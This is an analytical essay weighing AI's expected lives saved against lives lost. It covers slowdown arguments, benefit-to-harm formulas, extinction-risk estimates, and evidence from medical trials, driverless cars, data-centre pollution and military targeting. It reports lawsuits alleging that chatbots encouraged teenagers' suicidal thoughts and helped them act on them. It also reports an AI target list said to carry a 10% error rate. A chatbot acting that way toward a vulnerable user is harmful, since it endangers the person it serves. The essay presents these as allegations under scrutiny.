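# Expected lives saved and lost through AI: could the benefits be orders of magnitude larger than the harms?

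## What the claim says and how lives are counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) can prevent deaths, for instance by helping chemists find a drug or by detecting a heart attack that a doctor would have missed. It can also cause deaths through accidents, misuse or, in the worst case, human extinction. People who compare these effects often count expected lives. They multiply the number of lives saved or lost in each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Some conclude that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms by a factor of ten, a hundred or more. Others conclude that even a small probability of extinction outweighs every medical gain.

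The disagreement became political in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, while President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. A slowdown would delay whatever medical benefits AI will bring, but it might lower the chance of a catastrophe. Anyone who takes a side therefore has at least a tacit view of how many lives a slowdown would save and how many would be lost through the delay.

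### The claim and its opposite

At the end of November, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) put the claim bluntly in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, writing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than "even a moderate existential risk". Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, and an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of something about as final. The reason given is that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", a reversal of the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

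In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the same reversal as the slogan and means it literally. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone else now alive will die within some decades. A superintelligence might find treatments that change this, so Bostrom likens building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who doesn't pull the trigger stays healthy.

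Katja Grace (2026) made the opposite claim on the same forum three weeks before wolajacy's post. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she called the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" compared with the stakes of under-regulating it. She thinks badly designed rules will mostly slow things down by accident, and she considers that slowdown a small downside too.

Neither of them gives a number, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers does in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he explains why he agreed to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is right if 0.1 per cent means a tenth of a percentage point, since a thousandth of the world's more than eight billion people is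 over eight million. Gowers says he is very unsure how large the risk is, but his example shows that the expected number of lives saved can be large despite that uncertainty.

### Expected lives and the counterfactual

An expected number of lives is an average weighted by probability, and it need not match any possible outcome. Gowers's expected number is eight million, but the mathematicians' work would either make the difference between extinction and survival, saving everybody, or make no difference and save nobody. The average is useful for comparing a small chance of an enormous benefit with a better chance of a small one, but it is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it.

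The benefit-to-harm ratio, R, is the expected benefit divided by the expected harm, with both in the same unit. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the claim that the benefits are "orders of magnitude" larger, in the plural, requires an R of at least 100. An R of 3 would be a good reason to prefer a world with AI to one without it, but the claim would still be false.

Both halves of the ratio depend on what would have happened without the technology, or if it had arrived later. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It* (2026) argues that holding medical AI back could harm patients. One of its examples is Queen of Hearts, a program that reads electrocardiograms and recognises acute heart attacks that the conventional criteria miss. Suppose such a program flags a thousand heart attacks, and doctors using the conventional criteria would have caught nine hundred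 of them. The program then saves at most a hundred lives, and fewer if some of those hundred patients would have survived anyway or die despite treatment.

The number of lives AI saves also depends on how much sooner it brings a cure than human researchers would have. A post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence discusses the harm done by delaying powerful AI. Its author would like such AI to arrive a lot more slowly, but thinks this harm deserves a full discussion. The author puts deaths at roughly 150,000 a day, a little below Bostrom's figure, and writes that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of them. The author also argues that anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should now expect a good chance of one within years of the arrival of AI systems that can do human researchers' work. If that forecast is right, AI should be credited with preventing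 the cancer deaths between the early cure and 2200, but not those after 2200, which human researchers would have prevented on their own.

Harm needs the same treatment, because catastrophes can also happen without AI. Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the odds of various disasters, up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of a loss on that scale by 2050 at 8.5 per cent from any cause and at less than 5 per cent from AI. The remaining risk, at least 3.5 percentage points, comes from wars, viruses and the like. If AI helped avert some of these disasters, the lives saved would count as benefits. Any lives lost because AI made them more likely would count as harms.

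### Slower is a different question from never

A total comparison is between AI and no AI, while a marginal comparison is between AI now and either AI later or AI built more safely. Whether to slow down is a marginal question, but much of the argument over it relies on total comparisons. A small example with invented risks shows why that does not work.

Suppose that eight billion people are alive, that AI would end all dying on the day it arrives, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that it kills everyone instead. In expectation, launching it saves 7.92 billion people and kills 80 million, so R is 99. If the developers wait a year, about 62 million people die at 170,000 deaths a day, and 7.938 billion remain (leaving births aside). If a year of safety work cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the later launch saves 7.930 billion people, ten million more than launching at once.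 If the work cuts the risk only to 0.5 per cent, the later launch saves 7.898 billion, about 22 million fewer than launching at once. Whether waiting saves more lives depends on how much the work reduces the risk, and R for an immediate launch, which is 99 in both cases, does not measure that.

In this example, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by a little under 0.8 percentage points. Matthew Barnett favours speeding up AI, but in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) he describes one delay he would accept and one he would refuse. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. Barnett thinks those effects are too hard to predict.) He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one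 point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in that decade. The expected numbers of lives support both choices. Lowering the risk by ten points saves 800 million expected lives, compared with 62 million deaths in a year. Lowering it by one point saves 80 million, compared with about 620 million deaths in ten years at today's rate. His estimate of nearly a billion looks high, but the lower figure leads to the same conclusion.

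In the wide range between those two cases, the answer depends on what a year of delay achieves, and the disagreement is more about facts than values. Barnett doubts that delay would meaningfully lower the risk, because planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through large-scale use, not through pauses. Rishabh Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) reports that Amodei believes an additional year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could reduce the risk substantially, if developers spend the time making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

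Amodei still believes in AI's benefits, although his call for a slowdown is sometimes taken for a change of heart. In the same statement, he said that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* He also wrote that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits and that building it too fast would be reckless, according to Khaleej Times' *'Risks are serious': Anthropic CEO calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). These claims are consistent because the first is a total comparison and the second a marginal one.

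Luisa Rodriguez, presenting 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people would still use the current ones, in medicine and elsewhere. The lives lost to a slowdown are therefore the additional lives that newer models would have saved in the meantime. The 62 million a year in the example is an upper limit on that loss, since it assumes an AI that ends all deaths as soon as it is switched on.

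Wolajacy replies that a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, because progress in AI currently depends on enormous investment, which depends on momentum that would be hard to restore. Grace finds this close to incomprehensible. She compares it to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. The total comparison is the one to make if wolajacy is right that the choice is now or perhaps never, but not if Grace is right that development could resume after a pause.

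### Lives, years and money

So far, each life has counted equally, but no treatment prevents death for good. Joel Thayer, who urges AI companies in Townhall (2026) to use their computers to cure disease instead of developing self-improving AI, writes that cancer kills roughly 600,000 Americans every year. If AI cured cancer tomorrow, those patients would still die of something else, such as heart disease, dementia or a fall, some within months and others after half a century. A count of lives saved is therefore a count of deaths postponed, and it doesn't record by how long. It can also include the same person more than once. If doctors cure a woman of cancer at 60 and save her from a heart attack at 75, she counts as two lives saved. Similarly, anyone AI kills would have died later of something else, and a count of lives lost doesn't record how much later.

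Counting life-years, unlike counting lives, takes into account how long each death is postponed. One life-year is one year of one person's life. A 70-year-old American can expect to live about 15 more years, according to Coey (2026), who takes the figure from official US life tables. Bostrom puts the average remaining life worldwide at 40 years. If a technology saved eight 70-year-olds, each for 15 years, and killed three people who each had 40 years left, it would save five more lives than it took, but the 120 life-years gained would equal the 120 lost.

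Counting life-years instead of lives can just as easily favour AI. Ordinary medicine gives a 70-year-old at most those 15 years, because the risk of dying climbs steeply with age. Coey notes that if medicine could hold that risk at its age-70 level, the same person could expect about 50 more years, and if it could lower the risk to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would exceed a thousand years. A "life saved" may therefore mean 15 life-years or more than a thousand, and an estimate in lives does not distinguish between them. Most of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about the benefits comes from which of these they have in mind.

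A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life weighted by how good it is. Health economists usually give a year in full health a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0, so ten years with an illness that halves quality of life count as five QALYs. QALYs also include benefits that don't postpone death, such as relief from chronic pain. Bostrom uses quality weights more loosely, allowing life after superintelligence to be better than life now by whatever factor the reader finds plausible.

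The last unit is money. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that population is $10 million. Despite the name, this figure describes how people trade money against small risks of death. It is not a judgement of what any particular person is worth, or the cost of saving someone, which can be far lower. The value also rises with income, because poorer people have less to spend on safety.

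Economists like the value of a statistical life because it puts lives and everything else on one scale, which is also why it deserves some suspicion here. The first of the two Townhall columns cites a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research estimating that wider use of AI could save roughly $200–360 billion a year in healthcare costs. At $10 million per statistical life, that saving is worth as much as preventing 20,000 to 36,000 deaths a year, even if nobody lives longer because of it. The conversion is fine as long as readers know about it. The method is harder to apply to extinction. If people pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, it implies that they would pay $10 million to avoid certain death, but very few of them have that much.

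### How large the ratio can get

With the units in place, it is possible to work out how large R could be for any given probability of extinction, p. Take the most favourable case for AI. With probability p it kills all N people alive, and otherwise it saves every one of them. The expected harm is pN lives and the expected benefit is (1 − p)N lives. The size of the population cancels, which leaves

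R = (1 − p)/p.

This is an upper limit, because AI cannot save more people than there are. If AI saves only a tenth of the people it does not kill, R is a tenth as large.

For life-years, let G stand for the years that each person gains if things go well, divided by the years that each person loses if AI kills everyone. The same steps then give

R = G(1 − p)/p.

Rearranging the formula shows that the risk p must be no higher than G/(G + R) to reach a given ratio R. Bostrom considers two cases, which give a low and a high value of G. In a modest success, people with 40 years left gain another 20, so G is 20/40, or 0.5. In a spectacular one, the same people gain 1,360 years because medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so G is 1,360/40, or 34.

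Highest extinction probability p at which the benefit-to-harm ratio R can still reach the value shown (own arithmetic from the formulas above):

| Unit and assumption | G | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives; AI saves everyone it does not kill | – | 50% | 9.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Life-years; 40 left, 20 gained | 0.5 | 33% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Life-years; 40 left, 1,360 gained | 34 | 97% | 77% | 25% | 3.3% |

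The 97 per cent in the bottom row is Bostrom's own result. He compares a (1 − p) chance of living 1,400 years with a certainty of living 40, where p is the risk of annihilation, and concludes that developing superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as p is below 97 per cent. At that level, the expected benefits only equal the expected harms. For the benefits to be a hundred times the harms, p has to be below about 25 per cent even if survivors live 1,400 years, and below 0.5 per cent if they gain 20 years.

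Counting lives is a special case of counting years. The second formula gives the first row when G is 1, meaning that each survivor gains exactly as many years as extinction would have taken away. Anyone who counts lives implicitly assumes this, which overstates the benefit of a cure that gives an old patient a few more years.

Published estimates of p vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a group of "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts who put the probability of extinction by the end of the century at 0.38 per cent. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports a survey by Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers' median estimate was 5–10 per cent for extinction or similarly bad outcomes. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most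 Important Questions*, sees "about a 50% chance" that everyone dies. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, puts the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Week, and Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom describes their view, regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. If the survey's median is treated as the probability of extinction alone, expected lives saved are at most 9 to 19 times expected lives lost. That is roughly one order of magnitude, and it assumes that AI saves everyone if extinction is avoided. To reach two orders of magnitude, one must either count years of life instead of lives and expect centuries of extra life, or believe that the researchers' median is too high.

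R can also be large when the risk is great. A ratio of ten in lives is compatible with a one-in-eleven chance that everybody dies, which is over 700 million expected deaths. The ratio does not determine whether people ought to accept such a gamble because the average outcome is good.

The table ignores quality of life, an omission that matters most when the gain in years is small. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, the 60 years people would have in the 20-year case would be worth 120 of today's years, 80 more than the 40 they have now. G would rise from 0.5 to 2, and the limit on p for a ratio of ten would rise from 4.8 to about 17 per cent. In the 1,360-year case, the same doubling would raise that limit only from 77 to 87 per cent. The table also counts only people who already exist, and a reader who gives weight to those who might be born later will consider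 extinction a far greater loss.

The formula also leaves out partial catastrophes, since it assumes that AI kills either everyone or nobody. A Financial Times column, which appeared in The Irish Times as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, names a survivable disaster as one of three possible outcomes of the present AI rush. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction allows a ratio of about 260 expected lives saved for each one lost. But the same group put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1 per cent, which leaves about 1.7 per cent for catastrophes with survivors. If each of those kills exactly a tenth of the population, and AI goes on to save everyone who remains, the ratio falls to about 180. If each kills half, the ratio falls to about 80, and the benefits are no longer two orders of magnitude larger than the harms.

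## Deaths prevented and caused by AI so far

The ratios above depend on forecasts. AI is already used in hospitals, cars, phones and armies, so a record of the deaths it has prevented and caused would be a firmer starting point. The evidence varies greatly in quality, so each entry below has a grade. *Counted* means researchers compared deaths among people exposed to an AI system with deaths among similar people who were not. *Modelled* means somebody calculated the deaths from other quantities, such as miles driven or tonnes of soot. *Alleged* means a litigant or an unnamed witness asserts the connection and no court or independent investigation has confirmed it.

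### Medical trials

Many trials have tested medical AI, but few focused on deaths. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol looked back in 2024 at all 88 randomised trials published until then and found none whose main aim was to reduce mortality. Most measured an intermediate outcome, such as whether doctors found a polyp in the colon.

The first exception was a randomised trial in Taiwan with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024). A program analysed each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) and estimated the risk of death. Physicians in the alert group received a warning if a patient's score was higher than that of 95 per cent of a reference population. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3 per cent in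 the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates, was 0.83 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

A difference of 0.7 percentage points means one death prevented for about every 140 patients. If half the patients were in the alert group, 55 to 60 people who would otherwise have died survived the 90 days. The interval runs from about three people to about a hundred.

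This is the best entry in the prevented column, but it is still a little fragile. The top of the interval is almost 1, which would mean no effect. Lin and colleagues also don't know exactly how the alerts worked. More intensive care for patients with high-risk ECGs is a plausible explanation. Cardiac deaths among these patients fell from 2.4 to 0.2 per cent, but the interval for that reduction runs from 44 to 99 per cent. Many of the researchers may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the program.

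Another randomised trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, found no reduction in deaths. Its program alerted doctors to hearts that pump too little blood with each beat. In the alert group 4.3 per cent of patients died, compared with 4.5 per cent in the control group, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). Doctors who got alerts ordered no more heart scans than those who didn't (17.1 against 17.3 per cent of patients), so the alerts were unlikely to have saved many lives.

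Non-randomised evidence is more favourable. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found nine studies in which doctors used an AI system while treating patients. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one of those was a randomised trial. The largest of the three non-randomised studies followed the introduction of a warning system at 19 American hospitals, where a program scored patients every hour and remote nurses reviewed the scores. Patients who triggered an alert were 16 per cent less likely to die within 30 days (interval 10 to 22 per cent) than comparable patients at hospitals that had not yet installed the system. However, hospitals change in other ways while they install new software, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of those changes.

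If ten million hospital patients received the Taiwanese alerts with the same effect, about 70,000 fewer of them would die within 90 days. The trial's confidence interval gives a range of 4,000 to 130,000. The trial counted deaths, but these figures are modelled, and they assume that doctors elsewhere would respond to the alerts as the 39 in the trial did.

### Why an earlier diagnosis is not yet a life saved

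MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, is much larger than the ECG trials but further from showing whether AI affects deaths. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the software sorted mammograms in the AI group by whether they needed one reader or two. It also helped with detection.

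*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The ratio is 0.88, and a simple calculation from those counts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.65 to 1.2. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not meaningfully worse than screening by two radiologists, but it does not establish that it is better.

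Even a clear increase in detection would not show how many women live longer. Suppose a tumour would have caused symptoms when the patient was 60 and killed her at 66. If screening finds it at 58 and she still dies at 66, her survival after diagnosis rises from six years to eight only because she was diagnosed earlier. Screening also finds some tumours that grow so slowly they would never have caused trouble. Patients treated for these tumours do very well, which makes the treatment look effective even though it saved none of their lives.

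The number of interval cancers is a better guide to deaths prevented than the number of tumours found, because interval cancers are known to grow fast enough to matter clinically. The AI group had eleven fewer of them. If one in five of those would have been fatal, AI prevented about two deaths among 53,000 women, far too few for a trial of this size to detect. In cardiology, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a systematic review, also found better diagnosis across seven trials of early detection, but modest improvements in outcomes such as mortality.

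### Driverless cars

AI's effect on car crashes is easier to identify than its effect on cancer, and the driverless-taxi company Waymo publishes data on its crashes. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. They were involved in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent less frequent. The comparison excludes freeways.

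The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, has independently checked some of this. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and excludes incidents too minor for a human driver to report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, which is close to the company's own figure. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

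Critics object that the average human driver is a weak comparison, since the average includes old cars and people looking at their phones. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking and good sensors. The objection is fair when judging how much credit the software deserves, but it matters less for a count of lives, because the average driver is the one a taxi passenger would otherwise have met on the road. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars caused 90 per cent fewer injury claims than even recent models with human drivers.

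None of these figures is about deaths alone. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and a calculation from 2016 explains why. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate per mile is F, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, this probability must fall to 5 per cent when F equals the human rate. Solving for n gives

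n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F ≈ 275 million miles.

So the fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo has driven almost exactly that far, but federal crash reports for the year to May 2026 include one death, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and a passing car hit him and drove off. With one death, by the same reasoning, the fleet must drive about 435 million miles.

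The smaller a fleet's safety advantage over human drivers, the more miles it must drive to prove that advantage. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose true death rate is 20 per cent below the human one must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving the difference. For a 5 per cent improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Their formula gives roughly one billion miles for a 50 per cent improvement.

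Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to have prevented many deaths so far, however safe they are. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over the same 271 million miles. Local rates could change that figure somewhat, but hardly to more than a handful. By comparison, 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, and a 95 per cent reduction nationwide would have saved about 31,000 of them.

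### Chatbots and suicide

The best-known deaths attributed to AI are suicides by teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide what role the chatbot played. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him act on them. OpenAI denied causing his death, telling the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had circumvented its safeguards. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

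The deaths are confirmed, but the chatbot's role in causing them is alleged. Its share of each death could be anywhere from none to all. A boy's death counts in full if he would have recovered without the chatbot, even though illness, isolation or access to means may have been just as necessary, and not at all if he would have died that same week anyway. A court can find a company liable without settling this, because the law generally does not require a defendant's conduct to be the only cause.

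Lawsuits also cannot reveal the net effect, because families can sue over a death, but a person whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to go to court and may never tell anyone. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. The World Health Organization puts suicides worldwide at about 727,000 a year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the global average rate, there would be over 70,000 suicides a year among them even if the chatbot had no influence. If it raised or lowered that rate by 1 per cent, it would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year, a change too small to stand out in national statistics.

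### Air pollution from data centres

Far more deaths may come from the electricity that AI uses. *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, projected that pollution from the power stations and backup diesel generators that supply American data centres could cause as many as 1,300 premature deaths in 2030. The researchers projected how much power the centres would use, calculated the resulting pollution, and used a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate how much of it people would breathe and how many would become ill or die.

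No doctor could identify any of the 1,300 deaths, since a heart attack caused by soot looks like any other. That alone is no reason to reject the estimate. Regulators use the same method for coal plants and lorries, and the link between fine particles and mortality is among the better-established findings in public health. The estimate is weaker in its assumptions about how fast demand will grow by 2030, which power stations will meet it and how often the diesel generators will run. The power source matters because a data centre that runs on new solar power causes much less air pollution per kilowatt-hour than one that keeps an old coal plant open.

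The projection also covers all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. Servers with the specialised chips used for AI accounted for a little over 40 of those, or about a quarter. The AI share will presumably be larger by 2030. If it were half, AI would account for up to 650 of the deaths. Many of those who died would be old or sick people who lost a few years of life or less, so the entry looks smaller in life-years than in lives.

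### Targeting and drones

AI has probably contributed to more deaths in war than in any other area, but the figures for war are also the least reliable. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine *+972* that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said the army knew that about 10% of the names were wrong, and that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

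If the report is right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, but nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, or how many bystanders died with them. The number of deaths AI caused depends on what the army would have done without the list. AI caused none of them if officers would have picked the same people by hand, but if they would have lacked the staff to prepare so many strikes, it caused all the deaths in the additional strikes. In both cases, the officers who approved the strikes and the commanders who set the rules are morally responsible.

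AI's contribution to drone strikes can be roughly calculated. Some drones use software to steer the last stretch of their flight, where radio jamming often cuts off a human pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that this software raised Ukrainian hit rates from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Taking the middle of each range, (75 − 15)/75, or four-fifths, of the hits would not have happened without the software. This assumes the army would otherwise have launched the same number of drones, but it might have launched five times as many or used artillery. Many of the hits are on vehicles and guns. The software may also prevent deaths, because a drone that kills an attacker may save the people he was about to shoot.

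### Why there is no reliable total

Laid side by side, the entries look like this:

| Entry | Column | Grade | Size | Share of each death that AI could account for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG alerts in Taiwan | Prevented | Counted | 55–60 in one trial; interval about 3 to 100 | All, but only together with the doctors who acted |
| Waymo's cars | Prevented | Modelled | About three | All, including what better sensors and brakes contribute |
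| Chatbots and suicide | Caused | Alleged | A few court cases; net effect unknown | None to all |
| Pollution from US data centres | Caused | Modelled | Up to 1,300 a year by 2030 | About a quarter in 2023, probably more by 2030 |
| Target lists | Caused | Alleged | Unknown | All in strikes that would not otherwise have happened, none in the rest |
| Drone guidance | Both | Modelled | Unknown | Up to four-fifths of hits |

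The ratio of deaths prevented to deaths caused can take almost any value, depending on which entries in this table are included and what is assumed. The counted entries alone give 55 to 60 deaths prevented and none caused, which makes the ratio infinite. Adding Waymo's three lives to the deaths prevented and half of a year's pollution deaths to the deaths caused brings it below 0.1. Assuming that ten million hospital patients also received the ECG alerts raises it above 100. The last two calculations mix a trial from 2024 with a projection for 2030, and they cover different countries and populations, but no better-matched set of figures exists.

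Most uses of AI also don't appear in the records. If a man with chest pain consults a chatbot, the statistics will show whether he survived, but not whether the chatbot's answer sent him to hospital in time or reassured him so that he stayed at home and died. Even for driverless cars, where American companies must report crashes to the federal government, IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their mileage.

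A death with several causes can be counted more than once, even when the facts are known. The motorcyclist in the Waymo case would presumably have lived if he had kept his distance, if the Waymo car had been elsewhere or if the second driver had stopped in time. Separate tallies of deaths from motorcycling errors, driverless cars and bad human driving could therefore each include his death, and adding them would count it three times. The usual remedy is to ask how many deaths a particular change would prevent, such as replacing driverless cars with human drivers. That question has a sensible answer for Waymo but not for "AI" as a whole, because the word covers driverless cars, chatbots, lists of targets and programs that read heartbeats, and nobody can remove all of them and nothing else.

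### How far today's ratio could predict tomorrow's

Even if someone overcame these difficulties and found that today's AI saves a hundred lives for each death it causes, the main argument about advanced AI would hardly change, because it concerns a harm that has never happened. People have used chatbots on a large scale for a little under four years without a global catastrophe. If we round this to four years and use years in place of miles, Kalra and Paddock's formula rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only an annual probability of catastrophe above 53 per cent. Showing in the same way that the risk is below 0.1 per cent a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, during which the technology would also have to stay the same. Evidence about how the systems work can narrow the estimate much more than a death count can.

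Today's results are somewhat more informative about the benefits. They suggest that a good diagnosis prevents deaths only if doctors act on it and have an effective treatment to offer. More capable AI would face both obstacles, though it might reduce the second by finding new drugs. The trials are a weak guide to how capable future systems will be. Taj and colleagues found only one trial of a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, and the model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. But all the studies they found appeared between 2020 and 2025 and tested older systems than those now in use.

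Driverless cars provide the best case for extrapolating, and they fit Barnett's argument that technologies become safe through large-scale use. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that putting cars on the road when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Evaluating a slowdown requires the same kind of marginal comparison. It works for cars because a crash kills a few people at a time and engineers can correct the fault before the next one. An AI system whose first serious failure kills a large part of humanity would leave little opportunity for correction, and the safety record of driverless cars can't show whether such a failure is possible.

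## Earlier technologies as a guide to AI

AI's own record is too short to show whether its benefits will far exceed its harms, so people on both sides turn to older cases. Optimists cite vaccines and electricity, while pessimists cite the atomic bomb or the extinction of the Neanderthals. Each side is choosing a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the odds or effects of a new one, and that choice largely determines the estimate.

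The philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that one event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. Take a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons. Her estimated chance of dying within ten years is higher if it is based on smokers her age than on all 60-year-olds, and lower if it is based on marathon runners her age. There may be too few marathon-running smokers her age to give any estimate. Philosophers usually regard this as a problem for defining probability as frequency. Hájek argues that the other accounts, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief, have versions of it too.

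Insurers can work around the reference class problem because they make thousands of predictions, see who dies and keep the classes that predicted best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) defends this use of statistics for many predictions at once but concedes that it cannot settle an individual case, and advanced AI is one.

### Vaccines

Shattock, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, estimated that vaccines against 14 diseases prevented 154 million deaths between 1974, when the World Health Organization launched its global immunisation programme, and 2024. The measles vaccine alone accounts for 94 million of these. Children under five account for 146 million of the prevented deaths, so each death prevented added 58 life-years on average.

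The counterfactual is a world in which nobody received these vaccines after 1974. For measles and polio, the researchers simulated how the diseases would have spread. For tetanus and a few others, they used recorded deaths to estimate how many people would have died without vaccination. If a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of deaths reaches 80 per cent of children, it prevents 72 per cent of all deaths from the disease, so 28 recorded deaths imply 100 without it. The researchers also allowed for better treatment, which would have saved some of the same children without vaccines. They assumed that smallpox would not have returned, so the estimate excludes lives saved by smallpox vaccination, one of vaccination's greatest successes.

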